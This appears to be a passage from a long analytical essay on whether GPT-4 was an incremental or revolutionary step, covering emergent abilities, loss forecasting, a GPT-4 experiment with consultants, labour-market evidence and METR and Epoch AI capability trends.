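Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that users want whole answers. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 needs 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and of little use. By this reasoning, the rise from 1% to 82% in the 20-step example is a real improvement for the person who needs the answer, however accuracy on the individual steps changed. Higher accuracy per step also lengthens the tasks a model can finish. At 95% per step, it completes 13 or 14 steps about half the time, and at 99% it completes about 69 steps equally often.

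The argument is weaker when answers are easy to check or repair. A programmer who can test each attempt automatically may accept a 12% success rate, since ten independent attempts would produce at least one correct answer 73% of the time. A person who can spot the one wrong step in an otherwise good draft also benefits before the model is fully reliable. The threshold is sharpest when mistakes are serious and hard to see, as in legal or medical advice.

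Wei agreed that a smooth substitute score would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the score that users care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. OpenAI's coding forecast was a partial counterexample. It predicted the pass rate even though each program either works or fails, but only for problems that small models sometimes solved. Wei also showed that the loss itself bent sharply on one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. He doubted that any change of scoring could smooth out the results on another task, hindsight neglect, where accuracy fell across several model sizes before rising sharply.

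The two sides disagreed less than the word "mirage" implies. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual gains look sudden. They called this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on tasks that required a single choice rather than a chain of steps.

### Predicting abilities from loss

Later experiments have shown that some jumps remain under better scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. Performance on MMLU stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, and this turning point remained when answers were scored by the probability the model gave to the right one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) offered a possible reason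 for flat averages. As models grew, they at first did better on easy questions but worse on hard ones, and the two effects cancelled out. Sorting questions by difficulty let Wu and Lo predict where overall performance would start to improve.

Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition several times with different random seeds, which change details such as the starting parameters. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. Near the threshold where an ability appears, a forecaster may be able to give only the odds that a particular training run will produce it.

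Researchers usually forecast a benchmark score by predicting the loss from computing power, and then the score from the loss. The second step is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Details of the test also mattered. Scores on one set of common-sense questions improved predictably in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and different models.

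Other methods have done better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts the logarithm of accuracy directly from computing power, rather than from the loss. A simple power law fitted several popular benchmarks well when the ratio of training data to model size was held constant. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to forecast a model's performance from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's predictions for 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. Both results suggest that abilities are more predictable than the 39% figure implies, although a low average error can still hide the rare jumps that the dispute is about.

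Loss also predicts ability better within one family of models than across families. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on earlier evidence that models with the same loss and the same pretraining data have the same abilities, even if nobody could have said in advance what those abilities would be. Training after pretraining weakens the link between loss and ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can greatly change a model's scores without any change in the computing power used for pretraining. Forecasters who looked only at pretraining would have missed reasoning models' advance on the disguised block problems.

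*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. According to the review, it is still unknown which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump still appears when researchers change the score, the subset of questions or the prompt, and if they can find a mechanism behind it. Hindsight neglect fails the prompt test, because adding one worked example made the jump appear in a smaller model.

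### What smooth loss means for a "revolution"

OpenAI's forecast is good evidence that GPT-4 followed the trend between computing power and loss for the company's own method. It is weaker evidence about whether GPT-4 was a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, which depends on when an advance arrives. A company that suddenly used ten times as much computing power as anyone expected could stay on its loss curve and still produce a model years early. OpenAI's method could also have reached a lower loss than its rivals' methods with the same computing power, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing how much OpenAI used.

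A model can gain a new ability while its loss falls smoothly, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and learning it raises the probability a model gives the right token from 1% to 99%. The loss on that token falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005, too little to notice on the curve. A successful loss forecast therefore cannot rule out a new ability in GPT-4. Evidence for one has to come from particular tasks, and PaLM could already do well on hindsight neglect and Into the Unknown with the right prompt. Impressive single successes, like those in the "Sparks" paper, cannot show that an ability is new, because a smaller model might have succeeded occasionally too.

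The loss curve is least informative about a model's usefulness at work. As the 20-step example shows, a smooth improvement can turn an unreliable tool into a useful one. But occupations differ in how many steps their tasks have, how serious an error is and how easily someone can catch it. If GPT-4's reliability rose smoothly, the model should have become useful in some jobs well before others.

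## What GPT-4 changed for users and workers

OpenAI's own tests suggest that most people who switched from ChatGPT's standard model to GPT-4 would have noticed only a moderate improvement. For its blind comparisons, the company left out sensitive, very short and very common prompts and asked raters which answer the user would have wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that raters preferred GPT-4 to a model labelled "GPT-3.5 RLHF" on 70.2% of the prompts, but to "GPT-3.5 Turbo RLHF" on only 61.1%, the figure Scharth cited.

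GPT-3.5 Turbo was the model behind ChatGPT by March 2023, so 61.1% is the better guide to what a user gained by upgrading. The Elo formula from chess converts both results into rating gaps, where *p* is the share of comparisons that GPT-4 won:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

GPT-4 was about 149 rating points ahead of the weaker GPT-3.5 model and 78 ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In chess, a player rated 78 points below an opponent still scores 39% of the available points on average. If the ratings add up as they do in chess, Turbo was about 70 points ahead of the weaker GPT-3.5 model, which is almost as large an improvement as the one from Turbo to GPT-4.

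An average over everyday prompts can hide a large gain on difficult ones. Suppose two models do equally well on three-quarters of requests, such as drafting a polite email, and the newer model wins 95% of comparisons on the harder quarter. It would win 61% overall, about what OpenAI found, despite leading by more than 500 Elo points on the harder requests. Tests of harder work did show wide gaps. On LeetCode, a website of programming practice problems, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems and GPT-3.5 solved 12, although GPT-4 may have trained on some of the solutions. On OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5.

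Preference tests also don't measure how much better an answer is, so slightly nicer wording counts as much as avoiding a dangerous mistake. Raters can miss mistakes too, and OpenAI warned that GPT-4 often made false statements more convincingly than earlier models did. The 61% figure could therefore understate GPT-4's advantage on hard tasks, or overstate it if raters rewarded confident errors.

### An experiment with 758 consultants

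Narayanan and Kapoor, who thought professional exams were weak evidence of usefulness at work, had asked for studies of professionals using these tools. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported one of the largest in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). They worked with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that accepts about 1% of applicants. The 758 participants were about 7% of its consultants below management level. Their performance could affect their bonuses, so they had a reason to try hard.

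Each consultant first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. The study used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023.

About half of the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. The project had 18 parts, including proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce good answers to such tasks from simple prompts.

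The other half had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if someone just pasted in the material.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
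|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe project** | | | |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| **Brand recommendation** | | | |
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The published quality gain is lower than the 40% average improvement that Dell'Acqua gave VentureBeat in 2023. Design students with experience in footwear later regraded the work and found gains of 36% to 39%, which suggests that GPT-4's fluent style had not simply fooled the original graders, who were business students.

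Consultants who had done worse on the practice task gained most from GPT-4. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar result from an experiment with software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturing company. Less experienced developers used AI more readily and became more productive. The review also concludes that gains depend heavily on the task and are substantial for simple ones.

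About 16% of people without AI got the brand recommendation wrong, compared with 35% across the two groups with GPT-4. The GPT-4 group that took the course did worse than the one that didn't, perhaps because the course gave people more confidence in the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Graders who did not know the right answer found the arguments written with GPT-4 more coherent even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager would have had trouble spotting the bad reports.

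Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between suitable and unsuitable tasks a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could help skilled workers a lot and also mislead them. It does not show which happened more often in ordinary consulting, because the researchers chose the shoe tasks to suit GPT-4 and tested only one task that did not suit it.

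### From faster tasks to a bigger economy

The economic effect of such gains depends on how many tasks they reach. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock tried to count them in *GPTs Are GPTs*, an influential paper published in *Science* in 2024. The title is a pun on "general-purpose technologies", inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy. They called a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They found wide exposure, particularly in jobs that require a lot of education. Eloundou, Manning and Mishkin had also worked on GPT-4's economic evaluation, according to the credits in OpenAI's technical report.

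Exposure measures which tasks a model could speed up, not what will happen to a job. A programmer who finishes a task in half the time might lose work, or might get more of it because software has become cheaper.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made a forecast. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he used a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result for adding up small improvements across an economy:

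productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

For example, if AI affected 5% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and made them 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.65%. Acemoglu's own upper estimate was a 0.66% rise over ten years in total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour or capital cannot explain. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his forecast for total output as a rise of 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. Goldman Sachs had predicted a 7% rise in global output over ten years, according to Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*.

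Acemoglu suspected that even his low estimate was too high, because early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn. In the abstract of his 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he contrasts these with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success from which a model could learn. The consultants' brand recommendation task partly supports him, because GPT-4 missed the context in the interviews, although the task did have a right answer.

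His formula is simple, but the result depends on its inputs. If better models doubled both the share of tasks and the average saving, the gain would be four times as large. The calculation covers only savings on tasks, so it leaves out any gains from new products or scientific discoveries.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how long people take to change the way they work. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, argues that transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil places them among "the patient" in the debate over jobs, in contrast to "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work within about a decade.

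*AI as Normal Technology* separates a technology's invention from its use. Narayanan's slides on the essay give language models as an example of an invention and a code editor with AI as an example of a product. People first use such products for simple purposes, and only later adapt their work to them. By this account, GPT-4 was an invention, so its release alone could not transform the economy.

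Their claim can be true even though Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* found that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies in history, because many people can use a tool without using it much. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but people use it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The consultants' time savings on the shoe project amount to about a third more work per hour. If every hour of AI use brought that gain, output per hour across the economy would rise by only 0.2% to 1.2%.

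In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to adopt their view just because GPT-5 had disappointed them, since one product update is a poor guide to AI's long-run path. By the same reasoning, an impressive GPT-4 is not evidence against their view. A fair test requires data on adoption, jobs and output.

### Jobs, wages and productivity since 2022

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms, covering 4.6 million workers when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The lab ranked more than 730 occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and followed employment until April 2026.

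Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations, or about 12% over the whole period, and rose by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth, or about 7%. Among workers of all ages, it grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth and by 2.0% in the least exposed. Total employment changed much less because workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample.

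Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose 2025 study first identified it in these records, found that it remained after they controlled for interest rates and remote work and excluded technology companies. The lab also found that young people's employment did worse in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, but it found no clear pattern where people tend to work with AI. These results are what one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff.

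The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises several studies that complicate this explanation. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not. In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar pattern by age but no link to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring, and Tucker found that some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment.

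The wider economy makes the cause harder to identify. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) said that American job creation had been near zero over the previous year. When companies stop hiring, people looking for their first job suffer most. A general slowdown alone cannot explain why young workers did worse in exposed occupations, but those occupations may have slowed for other reasons, such as overhiring during the pandemic.

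Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effects. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may not answer honestly, and the form does not cover jobs they never advertised. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring.

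Some employers also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% had done so because of AI they were already using.

The evidence on wages is weaker. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate Banking Committee that faster work on individual tasks does not automatically produce measurable effects on wages or productivity. He pointed out that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who benefit from its help. The gains from time saved may also go to employers as profit or to customers as lower prices.

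Productivity figures show no revolution so far. The Stanford lab found no break in the growth of total factor productivity. In May 2026, it saw no evidence for seven of the 12 signs of an AI-driven economic transformation that it tracks, mild evidence for three and strong evidence for two. One of those two was the rising share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, but that rise began long before GPT-4.

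These figures are evidence against an immediate boom, but they cannot settle the argument between the economists. Acemoglu forecasts a gain of less than 0.07% a year, too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity. Even a much larger gain would be hard to see this early if most of it came after companies had reorganised their work.

### Separating GPT-4 from ChatGPT and later models

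ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out so close together that their effects on employment are very hard to separate. The Stanford comparison starts with ChatGPT, and attributing any change in its trend to GPT-4 would require data on which model people were using. Access also differed. At launch, GPT-4 was a paid service outside Microsoft's Bing (Fortune, 2023), whereas the easy public access that Rossi considered the game changer had come with the free ChatGPT.

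Later models probably account for a growing share of the effects. The decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations became steeper between 2025 and 2026, when many employers had moved on to newer systems. The largest changes in software development came with coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. Their explanation is that agents have mostly sped up writing the code, while developers must also decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it.

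A 30% increase in releases is still a large gain, and it is more recent than most economic statistics. Imas considers it too early for the effects of agents to appear in the data, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence. Any effect agents eventually have will be due to GPT-4 only to the extent that it encouraged companies to build them.

The consultants' experiment is the best evidence of what GPT-4 could do for workers, because everyone with AI used the same version of it. But the comparison group had no AI at all, so the 32% gain in quality doesn't measure GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. OpenAI cited research in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had already helped people with call-centre work, writing and programming, so the consultants might have made part of the gain with the free ChatGPT. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give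 some workers GPT-3.5 and others GPT-4.

OpenAI's business partners told the company that GPT-4 made it easier to build products that might have been possible with GPT-3.5, but that nobody had explored because the older model was too "sensitive" to work with. This is some evidence of a difference, though the claim is modest and the partners had an interest in GPT-4's success. The claim does fit the way errors compound in multi-step tasks, where a small gain in reliability at each step can make a product practical for the first time.

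## GPT-4's gain measured against the trend

When GPT-4 came out, there was no good measure of the long-run trend. Two research groups have since built measures that cover several generations of models. On the measure that goes back furthest, GPT-4 was a little under a year ahead of the trend in earlier models. That is a real lead, but AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend.

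### Why single benchmarks run out

A benchmark can separate two models only while both score in its middle range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, or reach their ceiling, within one to three years, but more than five years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-5. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU and its o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, so the tests on which GPT-3 had earned a meaningful score could reveal little about GPT-5.

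Epoch AI therefore used different benchmarks for each step when it compared the three generations. It picked tests that were widely cited at the time and on which the older model did poorly. This reasonably captures how progress felt, but it makes any step look large because low starting scores leave the most room for improvement. Epoch AI also lacked some scores for the original GPT-4, so it used scores from the June 2023 or April 2024 updates, which probably understates the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

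### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled about 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Each model tried each task about eight times.

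Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a curve to that decline:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. With a horizon of 3.5 minutes and a β of 0.8, roughly GPT-4's values, a model should succeed on 73% of one-minute tasks and 25% of 14-minute tasks.

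The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. The model doesn't have an even chance of solving every task of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5

In METR's original figures, the time horizon was nine seconds for GPT-3, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI's comparison uses these figures, which give a 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

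The two periods differ in length, so the fair comparison is the time per doubling. The 36-fold gain amounts to about 5.2 doublings (log₂ 36) in just over 33 months, and the 25-fold gain to about 4.6 doublings in 29 months. In both periods the horizon doubled about every six months. By this measure GPT-5, which disappointed many people when it came out, continued the trend at least as fast as GPT-4 had.

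METR (2026) revised these figures in January 2026 after re-testing 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Its estimate of GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose to 214 minutes. METR did not re-test GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because its software for running the tasks would have needed major changes to work with them. The newer figures in the table therefore combine the old estimates for those two models with the new ones for GPT-4 and GPT-5, as METR did when it refitted its long-run trend.

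| Step | Months | Growth, original figures | Months per doubling | Growth, newer figures | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 21.5 | 4-fold | 11 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 12 | 9-fold | 3.8 | 5.8-fold | 4.7 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33.5 | 36-fold | 6.5 | 23-fold | 7.4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25-fold | 6.3 | 61-fold | 4.9 |

GPT-4 looks more impressive when compared with GPT-3.5, which METR dates to March 2022. GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of 36 seconds, and GPT-4's was 5.8 times as long. More than half of the doublings between GPT-3 and GPT-4 came in the last 12 months, at over twice the earlier speed. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the 5.8-fold gain took 15 weeks, a doubling about every six weeks. On MMLU, however, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was larger than the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

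Small differences in the early figures greatly affect the calculated gain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4. Those rounded numbers imply an eightfold gain, or a doubling every four months.

### How far ahead of schedule GPT-4 was

AI Impacts estimates how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain, then subtracts the time that actually passed. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier data points and defines the past rate as the average between the first and last points of the current trend, not the slope of a line of best fit. In ambiguous cases, the researchers lean towards treating a curve as exponential.

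METR's data include three models from before GPT-4. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, GPT-3 had nine seconds in May 2020, and GPT-3.5 had 36 seconds in March 2022. From first to last, that is 4.17 doublings in 37 months, or one every 8.87 months. GPT-4 added another 2.54 doublings in 12 months:

months ahead of trend = 2.54 × 8.87 − 12 ≈ 10.5

METR's 95% range for GPT-4's horizon is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. At the bottom of that range, GPT-4 was less than a month ahead of the trend, and at the top it was about 19 months ahead. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a horizon of around 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so its test could not have measured such a jump, but GPT-4's horizon was far below that limit.

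Even the lead of 10 or 11 months is not "robust" in AI Impacts' sense, because the trend is based on only three data points, all of them OpenAI models. It leaves out Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. If either had a longer horizon than GPT-3.5, GPT-4's lead over the whole field was smaller.

Later releases fit a lead of about that size. At the old rate, the best models would have reached 3.5 minutes around February 2024. OpenAI's November 2023 update of GPT-4 gained almost nothing, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. The next large gain came in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 11 minutes. In METR's newer figures, GPT-4 therefore looks like a step up followed by a year of little progress.

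### Weak points in the early figures

METR could not test the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had withdrawn them. Kwa and colleagues used the closest available models, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent. They divided most of the tasks into short ones of up to 30 seconds and longer ones of a minute or more:

| Model | Success on short tasks | Success on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
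| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 23% |

The horizons of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 depend almost entirely on the short tasks, while GPT-4's depends mostly on the longer ones. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model can guess correctly a quarter of the time. Few tasks take between 15 seconds and four minutes, and both GPT-3.5's horizon and GPT-4's newer estimate fall in that range. The fitted curve has little data there, so the size of the step between the two models depends partly on the curve's formula.

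The rise from 1% to 23% is the most striking evidence for a leap. To do a longer task, a model has to issue commands to a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. The model standing in for GPT-3 often failed to write a command in the required format, even after a reminder. GPT-4 did all this well enough to finish some real work. But GPT-3.5 did not score zero, and gradual gains in reliability could explain the jump, as in the 20-step example. GPT-4 was still poor at recovering from its errors. In 12 of 31 failed runs, its November 2023 version kept repeating an action that had not worked.

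In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. At 80% success, GPT-4's horizon shrinks to about 37 seconds and GPT-3.5's to about ten. The gain is then closer to fourfold than sixfold, or about two doublings in the year. Over the long run, though, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. Marcus's objection is a strong reason not to assume that GPT-4 can reliably complete four-minute tasks, but a much weaker reason to doubt the growth trend.

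He also points out that the tasks are nearly all software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The horizons also depend on whose times set the scale. On a handful of real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Choosing different people would move every model's horizon up or down together and leave the doubling time much the same.

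The later figures have other weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in METR's data take between one and four hours, the range in which GPT-5 falls. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of early models less. METR also estimates that people's working times vary enough that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty to the horizons than this variation does, often a factor of two in either direction. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

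### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI deals with saturation differently, by combining 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different tests. If some models have been scored on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can then compare models that were never scored on the same benchmark.

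Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits *C*, *D* and α to all the known scores at once, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

Raw benchmark gains can mislead because benchmarks differ in slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are equally difficult on this scale, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points on the scale should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same improvement looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

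Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index oversimplifies what a model can do by reducing it to a single number, and developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without improving it elsewhere. Index points also have no natural unit, such as minutes, so equal gains may not be equally important.

The main problem in measuring GPT-4's gain is the shortage of earlier data. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but warned that its estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. In a separate test for acceleration, Epoch AI had to add an old GPT-3.5 result to extend the data back to March 2022. The index is therefore poor evidence of how much GPT-4 improved on earlier models, though it is good evidence of how long GPT-4 stayed in the lead.

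### The trend has steepened since 2024

Progress was faster after GPT-4 on both measures. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. Epoch AI estimated this acceleration at 90% and found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. In a more recent analysis, Epoch AI measured progress from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

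METR's doubling times have shortened in the same way. In its January 2026 figures, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing power and companies can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so fast.

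Part of METR's change comes from the new tasks. The old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. The new set lowered the estimate for GPT-4, at the start of the trend line, and raised the estimate for GPT-5, near the end, which made the line steeper. The agreement between METR and Epoch AI is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures favour problems with answers that a computer can check, and those problems are best suited to reinforcement learning.

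Progress may have accelerated again in late 2025. In November 2026, METR reported on Anthropic's progress after studying the company from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

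Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in everyday research than such curves suggest. He writes that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. His argument concerns the gap between tests and actual work, and the bend still appears in the test results.

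Neither Epoch AI nor METR has dated a break in the trend to March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Epoch AI had so little data from before then that it could hardly have found one, but METR's figures also suggest there was no break. The change of pace that came with reasoning models is a stronger candidate.

### How steady growth can be incremental and revolutionary

A trend that doubles at regular intervals looks steady on a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same space, but each doubling adds more time than the last. GPT-3.5 added 27 seconds to GPT-3's horizon, GPT-4 added almost three minutes to GPT-3.5's, and GPT-5 added three and a half hours to GPT-4's.

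People who expect progress in equal amounts will therefore keep being surprised, even when the trend hasn't changed. A linear trend is the wrong baseline for GPT-4, because growth was already speeding up before its release, and Kwa and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the full record badly. But it is a natural assumption for someone who has seen only two or three models. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the horizon grew by an average of 11 seconds a year. At that rate, GPT-4's extra 174 seconds would have taken about 16 years instead of one. By AI Impacts' formula, GPT-4 was 15 years ahead of the linear trend, a "moderate" discontinuity.

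Steady growth can also cross an important threshold. Kwa and colleagues judged that a ten-minute task can be the smallest meaningful step in a real software project, and that the shortest tasks worth paying for on their own take about an hour. GPT-4's time horizon was shorter than both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, nearly two years and about four doublings later.

Computer chips are the best-known precedent for incremental improvements adding up to a large change. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recalls that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, saw that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and expected this to continue. Together, these improvements made the personal computer possible. AI has its own examples. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984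 and 2018, the period in which they overtook the best human players. It also found none in image recognition when AlexNet won a 2012 competition, although that result turned much of the field towards deep learning.

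## Forecasts made in 2023 and what later models showed

Some of the best-known verdicts on GPT-4 were also predictions about later models. Sam Altman expected the next step to be as large as the last one, Bill Gates expected a plateau, and Gary Marcus expected larger models to remain unreliable. By December 2026, Altman's forecast had held up well and Gates's had failed. Marcus's is harder to score because the strongest models can now prove famous theorems, but many still guess when they don't know a fact.

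### What Marcus, Gates and Altman predicted

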